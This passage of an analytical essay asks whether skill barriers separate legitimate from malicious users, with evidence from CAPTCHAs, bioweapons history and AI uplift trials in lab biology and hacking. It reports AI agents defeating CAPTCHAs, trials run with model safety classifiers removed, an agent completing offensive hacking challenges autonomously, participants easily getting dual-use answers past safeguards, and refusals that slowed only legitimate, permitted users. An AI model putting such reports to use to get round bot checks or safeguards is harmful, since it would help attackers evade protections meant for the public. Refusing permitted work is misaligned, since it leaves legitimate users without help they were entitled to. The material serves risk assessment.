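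The marks for children are still 85% and 80%, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Testers now start with 50 children and add groups of 50, up to 200 in total, only while the result remains uncertain. CPSC calls packages that pass both tests child-resistant and "senior-friendly".

Some manufacturers argued that caps older people could open would also be easier for children. Lowering the threshold in the model does have that effect, but manufacturers could also change the design. When CPSC tested newer reclosable packages, 95% to 99% of people aged 60 to 75 could use them, and the packages kept out 97% to 100% of children. One package, which opened when the user lined up two arrows and pushed the cap upwards, could be used by 99.2% of the older adults and kept out 97% of children, which corresponds to a d of about 4.3. Each percentage comes from a sample of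 roughly 100, so this is a rough estimate, but it is about twice the gap that the pass marks require. The gap is probably this large because older adults have lost some strength but still understand arrows better than a four-year-old does.

A slightly weaker cap can also protect children better if more owners close it. The CPSC put the child resistance of an ordinary or misused package at less than 9%. Suppose one cap stops 95% of children when closed and another stops 90%, and take invented figures of 20% of owners leaving the first open and 5% leaving the second open. If an open cap stops 9% of children, the stricter cap stops about 78% overall and the easier one about 86%. The CPSC could not say how many poisonings the new test would prevent.

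Child-resistant packaging is a favourable case for gating on ability, because adults and small children differ greatly and designers could look for a skill on which they differ even more. Next year's four-year-olds will be no more capable than this year's, and they won't practise for months or hire someone more skilled. An AI developer faces malicious users who may become more capable over time, practise or hire help, and who may have the same education as the users it wants to help.

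### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to distinguish people from programs, such as reading distorted letters or picking out the pictures that contain a bus. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the premise as economic, in that the task should take little effort for a human and a lot for software. This is Spence's condition, and CAPTCHAs met it for a time.

By 2023, several common types of CAPTCHA no longer separated people from bots. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compares results from 1,400 people, who solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs between them, with figures for bots from earlier papers.

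| Type of test | Human time | Human accuracy | Bot time | Bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking a checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3.1–4.9 seconds | 71–85% | 1.4 seconds | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 seconds | 50–84% | under 1 second | 99.8% |
| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 17.5 seconds | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCaptcha) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 14.9 seconds | 98% |

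The bots were more accurate in every row, and they were also faster than the typical person except on reCAPTCHA's images. The comparison is imperfect because the bots and the people were given different puzzles. The human scores for distorted text also measure how often participants agreed with one another, and they rise to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. But even with generous allowances, d is negative for distorted text, which means the bots are better at it than people. A stricter threshold would therefore refuse people faster than it refused bots.

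*Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) compared a bot and a human solver in the same browser set-up and found no statistically significant difference in how many challenges each needed, a result close to d = 0.

Legitimate users also vary in speed. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by an average of 0.09 seconds per year of age, or about 3.6 seconds between the ages of 30 and 70. They found no link with education, but *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of university students, found that first-year students were the slowest and final-year students the fastest. Practice helped too, since a first attempt at the checkbox test took 35% longer than a tenth. A website that tightened its time limit to catch slow bots would therefore refuse older and less practised people first.

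Boredom can make people abandon a CAPTCHA, but it doesn't affect bots. Searles and colleagues paid the participants in a follow-up study, yet 174 of the 574 who started gave up before the end. People who met the tests while creating an account were more than twice as likely to give up as those who knew that solving CAPTCHAs was the task. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in the account-creation group but raised it by half in the other group.

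Designers have since tried harder puzzles, on which people again outperform models. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. Two human annotators solved 94.1% of them, while three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. A much smaller model scored 11.4% before training on such puzzles and 70.5% afterwards. Four puzzle types accounted for three-fifths of the remaining gap between its score and the human one.

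The difference between 94.1% and 70.5% corresponds to a d of about 1. This conversion is loose because the variation here is between puzzles, not between users. But it suggests why harder puzzles alone would not make the gate effective. At d = 1, puzzles hard enough to stop the trained model nine times in ten would also stop most people.

Repeated attempts also helped the small model, but it kept failing some puzzles. With five attempts at each puzzle, it solved 86.0%. If each attempt had independently had a 70.5% chance of success, it would have solved 99.8%. This gives designers a reason to look for tasks that a whole class of attackers consistently fails, though the advantage may be brief if a few thousand training examples are enough to remove it.

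Other tests showed the same unevenness. In *COGNITION* (2025), models solved 42.3% of puzzles on a single try. They recognised objects reliably but did poorly on tasks that needed precise location, ordering or counting. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of puzzle. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90% on the plain versions and 62% on harder variants of five of the ten kinds.

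When Song and colleagues also checked whether the agent's actions were consistent with a proper way of solving the puzzle, the highest average score was 45%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8%, down from 88.0% on the same kinds of puzzle without the check. Song and colleagues' main results include no human scores, so it is unclear how many people would fail the check. These models are also older than the best available at the end of 2026.

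A newer and stronger model can still fail a simple puzzle. In September 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that a CAPTCHA had stumped a bot described in an Anthropic cybersecurity report. According to an account quoted in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026), the bot was a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it, and it took so long to pick the odd shape out that the test expired. This is only one transcript, but it illustrates that ability is specific to a task. An attacker with a high general level of skill may fail a particular gate and still be dangerous elsewhere.

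Many websites no longer rely on puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) found 35,786 sites that used one of four common bot checks. On 67% of them the check was reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no puzzle and scores each visitor on behaviour and other signals. The owners of these sites now screen visitors by who or what they appear to be, instead of testing what they can do.

### Computational postage for email

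In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed using processing time alone to deter email spam. A sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle before sending each message. Someone writing to a friend would not notice a few seconds of computation, but a spammer sending millions of messages would need a great many computers.

The proposal does not depend on anyone's expertise, but it has the same problem as a skill gate, because legitimate senders and spammers both have computing power. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. One calculation used the price per message that would make spam unprofitable, and the other allowed for spammers who take over other people's insecure computers and use their processing time. Both gave similar levels of difficulty. They then compared these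 levels with data on real email from a large internet provider and found that significant numbers of legitimate senders could not have kept up their normal volume.

Suppose each message takes one minute of computation, so one computer can send 1,440 a day. A sports club with one machine would need about three and a half days to email a newsletter to its 5,000 members. A spammer with 10,000 hijacked machines could send 14.4 million messages a day, and the machines' owners would pay for the electricity. The computation would cost the spammer less than the club, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Requiring more computation per message would hurt both, but the club would give up first.

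Debin Liu and Jean Camp replied in *Proof of Work Can Work* (2006) that the scheme could succeed if the puzzle's difficulty depended on the sender's reputation, with easy puzzles for senders with clean records and hard ones for those with a history of spam. This would restore the difference in effort that Spence's condition requires. But the difference would come from records of each sender's past conduct, and the puzzle would only enforce it.

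## Tacit knowledge as a barrier in biology

The skill barrier that people most often count on in biology is the difficulty of laboratory work. The argument for it rests on tacit knowledge, an idea that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi developed in the 1950s and 1960s. Polanyi started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same, and someone who has read the physics of balance will still fall off a bicycle at the first attempt. Polanyi thought that scientists depend on this kind of know-how and pass it on largely through apprenticeship. Gillum (2023), in *Making of a Biosafety Officer*, applies the term to a career in laboratory safety, where people's qualifications range from high school diplomas to PhDs and they learn much of what they need on the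 job.

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from written sources alone, and that every team that did succeed had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why it stays unspoken. Experts could write some of it down, but they keep it secret or don't realise that a reader needs it. Some of it is physical, like balancing on a bicycle. The rest is shared by a community, like the unwritten habits of drivers and cyclists in a particular city.

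*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), a biosecurity essay from the research organisation SecureBio, uses similar categories, which it calls weak, somatic and communal. It adds that an estimate of risk depends less on these categories than on which skills an attacker needs and how long they take to learn. It estimates that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. Separating manual skill, judgement and team know-how is useful for a skill gate because different things could replace each of them.

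| Kind of know-how | Example | How people usually get it | What might replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual skill | Measuring a very small volume of liquid accurately | Practice | A robot or a simpler kit |
| Judgement | Working out why an experiment failed | Years of experience, usually with mentors | Advice from a model, if it is right and the user can act on it |
| Team know-how | Passing work from one group of specialists to the next without ruining it | Working together for a long time | Nothing obvious |

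### Evidence from weapons programmes

The best-known evidence that know-how holds attackers back comes from governments that had ample money and trained staff. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*) describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and extensive written instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of further experiments. The finished weapon differed from the original. The factory staff who produced the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed on-site help from its designers, who worked at a separate institute.

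Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that written instructions leave out some of what their writers know, and that each laboratory has to adapt them to its own equipment, supplies and staff. Some know-how is spread across a team, so no one member has all of it, and it tends to be lost when the team splits up. Secret programmes learn slowly because precautions against detection get in the way. This account fits Aum Shinrikyo, whose trained scientists repeatedly failed with biological weapons. Even after a microbiologist produces an agent, turning it into a weapon takes further stages that each need different skills. Both the American and Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not solve.

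On this view AI changes little, because step-by-step guidance from a model is still written instruction. A novice can't tell when the guidance is wrong, and even correct guidance doesn't provide the manual skill or the experience needed to adjust a procedure to local conditions. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore wants governments to concentrate on using export controls and on-site inspections to disrupt how covert programmes acquire expertise and fit their stages together, and is wary of regulating each new technology on the basis of worst-case scenarios.

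The Soviet cases are strong evidence that manuals alone don't pass on the necessary skills, but they are less clear about whether advisers can. At Stepnogorsk, new arrivals who could watch the work and answer questions filled the gaps left by the written instructions. A chatbot that answers questions and examines photographs falls somewhere between a manual and a visiting colleague, and history can't show which it resembles more. The Soviet factories were also making weapons in bulk to a military standard, and an attacker with a more modest aim might need fewer of the skills that the factories' staff lacked.

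Tacit knowledge has one advantage over most other skill gates because legitimate users can acquire it openly. A student who joins a laboratory has a supervisor and can ask a more experienced colleague why something went wrong. Someone with a violent purpose has to learn alone, or enrol and conceal that purpose for years. The hurdle is therefore harder for the malicious novice than for the legitimate one, which satisfies Spence's condition. This advantage disappears if the malicious user is already trained, and it shrinks if a model can do some of a supervisor's job in private.

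### The dispute over lab inexperience

The debate over whether tacit knowledge is a barrier to misuse predates chatbots. Tucker (2011) described a disagreement about whether terrorists could recreate dangerous viruses from synthetic DNA. Sceptics thought this took years of hands-on experience, while other scholars expected "de-skilling", in which the technology would gradually require less tacit knowledge until non-experts could use it. Revill and Jefferson called tacit knowledge a somewhat slippery concept and argued that information and communications technology had already eroded parts of it.

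In October 2026 Jia and colleagues, arguing the de-skilling side, objected that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from measuring liquids with a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before, which makes several separate barriers look like a single high one. They accepted that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but thought the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year in iGEM, a contest in engineering biological systems.

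Turner's *October 2026 links* (2026) quotes a later passage of the essay, in which Jia and colleagues estimate that a novice can learn many of the other skills needed to produce a virus in days and become competent, though not perfect, within a few weeks. They add that imperfect technique can still give usable results. They claim that lab skills were not what held back novice weapon makers in the past, but they do not claim that anyone with basic lab skills could immediately develop a biological weapon.

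That historical claim is partly right about Aum. The group released a vaccine strain of anthrax in 1993, and better manual skill would not have prevented that mistake in choosing the strain. Brent and McKelvey, who reject tacit knowledge as a basis for safety assessments, cite a different example, Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who killed 77 people in 2011. He taught himself to make a large bomb without any apprenticeship, and they consider that work more complex than the basic laboratory handling of animal viruses. However, explosives are not living organisms, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends heavily on how unpredictably organisms respond to handling and surroundings.

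The figures for graduates and competitors show that people can learn laboratory skills, but nearly all of those people had teachers. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that lab skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory and sense memory that people can't get from reading. The two sides could both be right, because they describe different cases. Jia and colleagues examine what the easiest harmful project requires, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examines weapons programmes that aimed for mass production. They would disagree about a novice who works alone, with good equipment and a chatbot, on tasks of moderate difficulty.

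If Jia and colleagues are right, basic laboratory skill can't separate legitimate from malicious users, because so many people in both groups have it or could get it in a few weeks. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account implies that a lone attacker can't match an established team, but that barrier doesn't separate legitimate from malicious people who already belong to one.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 novices of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Active Site randomly assigned 77 novices to use the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Earlier hands-on studies had involved ten people or fewer,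 or had been much shorter.

Participants had at most two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so many would meet OpenAI's definition of a novice as someone with a basic technical background. They attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory near Boston over eight weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial could measure what the models were able to contribute rather than how well the companies' filters worked.

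Together, the five tasks modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't replicate on its own. The staff gave participants objectives and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond safety training, so they had to work out for themselves what to use and how. Active Site blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

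Hong and colleagues had fixed their main measure in advance, which was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

| Task | Completed with internet and AI | Completed with internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
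| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The models did not increase the number of people who completed the core tasks, which was four with AI and five without it. The P value was 0.759, which means that if the models had made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest difference was in growing cells (P = 0.059), where AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This evidence is weaker than it appears because Hong and colleagues compared several tasks in two sets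 of participants, and each additional comparison raises the probability that at least one result will be significant by chance.

Hong and colleagues also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step, except the one at the end of the DNA task. The models apparently helped people start and get further, though few in either group finished.

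Active Site's own report on the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, stresses that a novice who fails any one of the core tasks fails overall. But the same able or persistent people seem to have succeeded repeatedly, with or without a model. About 12 people in the AI group completed the DNA task and about 14 produced the virus. If those successes had been independent, only about two people would have managed both, yet four completed all three core tasks. In the internet-only group, fewer than two people would have been expected to manage both, yet five completed all three. Participants in that group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to succeed at growing cells.

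In the trial, the strength of the skill barrier differed by task. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because beginners usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it using only the internet. A safeguard that depended on that skill would stop fewer than half of such people. Requiring all three core tasks would be a much stronger barrier, since 94% of participants failed to complete them all, but everyone in the trial had a legitimate purpose, so the people stopped were legitimate beginners.

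The ban on outside help put the participants in the position of an attacker working in secret, who can't ask a colleague. Real students can ask for help and would presumably have done better, so the barrier is probably lower for most legitimate novices than for malicious ones.

Finishing the core tasks is also far short of building a virus from start to finish, let alone making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to join the stages together. The 6% who finished showed separate skills under favourable conditions. However, they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker could take longer.

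### What low completion does to statistical power

A trial can find no significant difference because there is no effect or because the trial was too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

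The tasks turned out to be much harder than that. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level in the test that Hong and colleagues used. That would be a completion rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the rate without AI. If AI had only doubled the number of completions, the difference would not have been significant. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

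Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true multiple lies in that range, which runs from AI reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. The probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than one fixed in advance, but it does make a very large effect from the AI models tested unlikely.

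The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, but the virologists' error is what we would expect from Polanyi's account, since people who have practised a skill for years easily forget how much of it they didn't learn from reading.

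After the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. They expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026.

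An essay published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, presents one organiser's lessons from the trial. The trial bears directly on only one threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Its results may also understate what the models could do, because they depended partly on how skilled the participants were at using them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have used pictures to help solve laboratory problems. But the participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than the others, so using the models more was not enough on its own.

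METR's essay recommends running such trials about twice a year. AI companies released four leading models while this trial was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million, but according to the essay, finding staff who could run it was the greater difficulty. Trials with teams of experts, who may be the more dangerous users, would be harder still, because experts are hard to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

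### Novices at a computer

The results are very different for written and computational problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models. Novices with access to several models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

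Four of the problem sets had scores from experts who had used the internet but not AI, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because Zhang and colleagues gave them ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently failing to ask for, or to accept, the models' best answers.

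The samples were small. Ten people without a scientific background worked through the written questions over two months, switching between AI and no AI from one task to the next. Another 47, who had studied technical subjects and could program, typically did a single long task each. Because the hundreds of written answers came from only ten people, they are weaker evidence about novices in general than about those ten. A few participants found some of the questions posted online, and some had experience testing models. Participants also knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

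A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that average accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so the novices were still wrong most of the time. The ratio of those averages is below 4 even allowing for rounding, so 4.16 probably comes from a different way of combining the tasks. The post also notes that the task closest to real dual-use work gave the noisiest results.

On the bell curve from the previous section, a rise from 5% to 17% is a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations, and the Active Site trial's rise from 55% to 69% of people growing cells successfully is a gain of about 0.4. The conversion is rough, since one figure counts correct answers and the other counts people, but it makes the studies look less contradictory than ratios of 4.16 and 1.25 do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two studies that AI may add much more to digital analysis than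 to physical work. That is still the most likely reading, because the novices at computers outperformed experts, while most of the novices in the laboratory did not finish.

The results imply more overlap between the abilities of legitimate and malicious users than the modest accuracy suggests. If a model alone does better than a novice with the model, the novice's own ability contributes little or nothing to the result. On problems of this kind, knowledge of biology can no longer separate novices from experts, let alone legitimate users from malicious ones. The models' own safeguards did little to compensate, since 89.6% of the participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual-use work.

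Experts can also gain from models. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's (2026) report on its tests of the model, describes a written exercise, with no laboratory work, for 33 biologists with PhD-level training. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. The gain is large enough to count against the premise that experts have little to learn from a model.

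### Missing know-how or wrong advice

The failures in the Active Site trial are evidence for the tacit-knowledge barrier only if missing know-how caused them. The trial report contained signs of another cause. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in choosing what to use for the DNA task. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey manual technique better than text.

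*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examines the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting the laboratory work for this task, participants had to choose on paper which pieces of DNA to join and how. The trial had recorded 56 people as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed. On those figures, most of the failures happened in the laboratory, where one would expect inexperience to show.

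The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted just what people used in their last attempt, and found that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

| What happened to the 77 people in the AI group | Number |
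|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Chose the wrong DNA or the wrong method | 31 |
| Chose correctly but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Nearly half of the 65 failures thus came from an error that people could have avoided without touching any equipment. Only about a quarter came at the bench after a correct choice. As a rough upper estimate, if a better model had led all 60 people who asked for materials to the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, or 32% of the group, compared with 18% of those with the internet alone. This is an upper estimate because the people who chose correctly were probably more able than the rest. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

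Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly reply that these failures illustrate the problem. The novices lacked the judgement to recognise wrong advice that an expert would have caught, and judgement is part of tacit knowledge. But this barrier lasts only as long as the model makes such mistakes, because a novice who blindly follows correct advice does as well at that step as an expert who checks it.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the 2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when participants worded questions poorly, as novices often do. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their comparison is good evidence that one obstacle has weakened, but it covers only the quality of advice and doesn't measure how many more novices would now finish. The hands-on failures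 of the remaining 17 people would still need another remedy.

### Judgement and manual work in 2026

Newer models still struggle with some kinds of judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics, each cut off where the laboratory had to choose its next step. It graded each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided, and biologists checked every task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, with the other three agents well behind. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment.

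However, a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the model had the relevant knowledge. This suggests that a model may do better with an expert who can give such hints than with a novice who can't. If so, experts would still have an advantage in judgement after losing their advantage on factual questions. The scores are limited as evidence about misuse because they measure agreement with one laboratory's decisions rather than correctness, each agent had only one attempt at each project, and the choices arise in original research, which is harder than copying something already known.

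Other developers are now testing models on more ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks in November 2026 that require the model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI explained that earlier tests used charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Supervisors help students interpret such material. A model that did this well would give a novice working alone help closer to what visiting colleagues provided at Stepnogorsk than to what the manuals provided.

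So far, AI seems to help practising scientists less with laboratory work than with desk work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Manual skill is the kind of tacit knowledge that is hardest to supply through better advice.

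A machine could supply this skill instead. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that Sequitur Research tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, using harmless organisms as stand-ins. A simulation leaves out many of the local irregularities that delayed the Soviet factory, so success in a simulation would not show that a machine could cope with a real laboratory. But if automated laboratories become reliable and sell their services widely, customers will no longer need manual skill, and the laboratories' operators will have to decide whose orders to accept.

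## Complexity as a barrier in hacking

In hacking, machines took over much of the skilled work long before AI. Breaking into a computer once required understanding the system well enough to find a flaw and programming well enough to exploit it. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, recalls that seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier thinks the claim was partly bravado, but it dates from a time when causing serious damage required skill.

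"Script kiddies" is a derisive name for people who understand neither computers nor security and run attack tools written by others. As these tools spread, the number of potential attackers grew. Schneier describes this as a widening gap between skill, which is knowing how to do something, and ability, which is being able to get it done. Anyone with a copy of a skilled person's tool has some of that person's ability and needs little of the skill. Safeguards that depend on skill weaken as this gap widens, because ignorance no longer limits what a user can do.

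Schneier also suggests why skill and good intentions may once have gone together. Doctors know how to poison people, and bridge engineers know how to blow up a bridge, but murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. He attributes this to their long training, which teaches a moral code along with the skill. One reader of the essay commented that teachers also tend to fail students who seem dangerous. The argument is weaker for hacking than for medicine, since many hackers teach themselves and some professionals attack computers on behalf of governments. A lack of training doesn't make someone dangerous either, since a beginner who takes up security to protect a school's network has had no more training than a script kiddie.

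### Why attack tools spread faster than laboratory skills

A copied program is identical to the original, so it includes whatever its author learned while writing it. The Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, by contrast, needed more than written instructions. An attacker using software also often learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked, whereas a novice growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells have died. A failed attempt uses few resources, so an attacker can repeat it against thousands of other computers, although each attempt may leave traces that alert the owner.

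Older attack tools, however, relied on particular flaws and stopped working once the owner repaired them, and a script kiddie could not adapt the tools. Some targets also required local knowledge. Ersin Uzun, who directs a cybersecurity institute, argued in *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* (Communications of the ACM) that attacks on industrial control systems need a deep understanding of the particular site, which AI tools alone may not have. The staff at Stepnogorsk had to work out similar know-how for themselves. But an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar system, write a program for it and revise the program when it fails, so it can do some of the adapting that a fixed tool left to its user.

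### What novices can do with AI help

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, measured how much code written by AI models of mid-2025 helped novices with eight hacking tasks. The 38 participants made 101 attempts, some with the code and some with only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks.

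A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. A randomly chosen person with the code had an estimated 59% chance of outdoing a randomly chosen person without it, equivalent to a gain of about 0.3 standard deviations on the bell curves used earlier. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, so it included 50%, which would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few for this analysis to detect an effect.

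The weakest participants gained the most. Among people who worked both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this gain may be luck, since people who do badly on one attempt tend to do better on the next. If the pattern is real, AI removed nearly half of the performance gap that a skill gate would rely on.

A larger trial found weaker evidence of uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models from 2025. The challenges included three simulated end-to-end attacks, and almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion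 rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with a technical background, but the trial's estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. In the Active Site trial in biology, AI users similarly reached more of the intermediate steps but finished no more often. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the RAND participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. They were attacking practice systems with permission, so the refusals slowed only legitimate users.

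By the time RAND published the trial in May 2026, newer tools had already made it out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that lets a model write and run software on its own. They used models available in April 2026. People in the original trial had eight hours. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

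The two results differ so much partly because participants with a chatbot had to understand its advice and act on it, while the agent carried out the attack itself. The agent's case is therefore close to that of d = 0.

However, no novices took part in the follow-up. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same, though they accept that some people would find the installation daunting. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress left by a different model. Nobody was watching the targets for intruders or responding to them.

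Models have since passed harder tests, though these also provide little evidence of what a novice could do with the models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported on 1 December that two models had solved the hardest practice network AISI had built, which contained no planted flaw.

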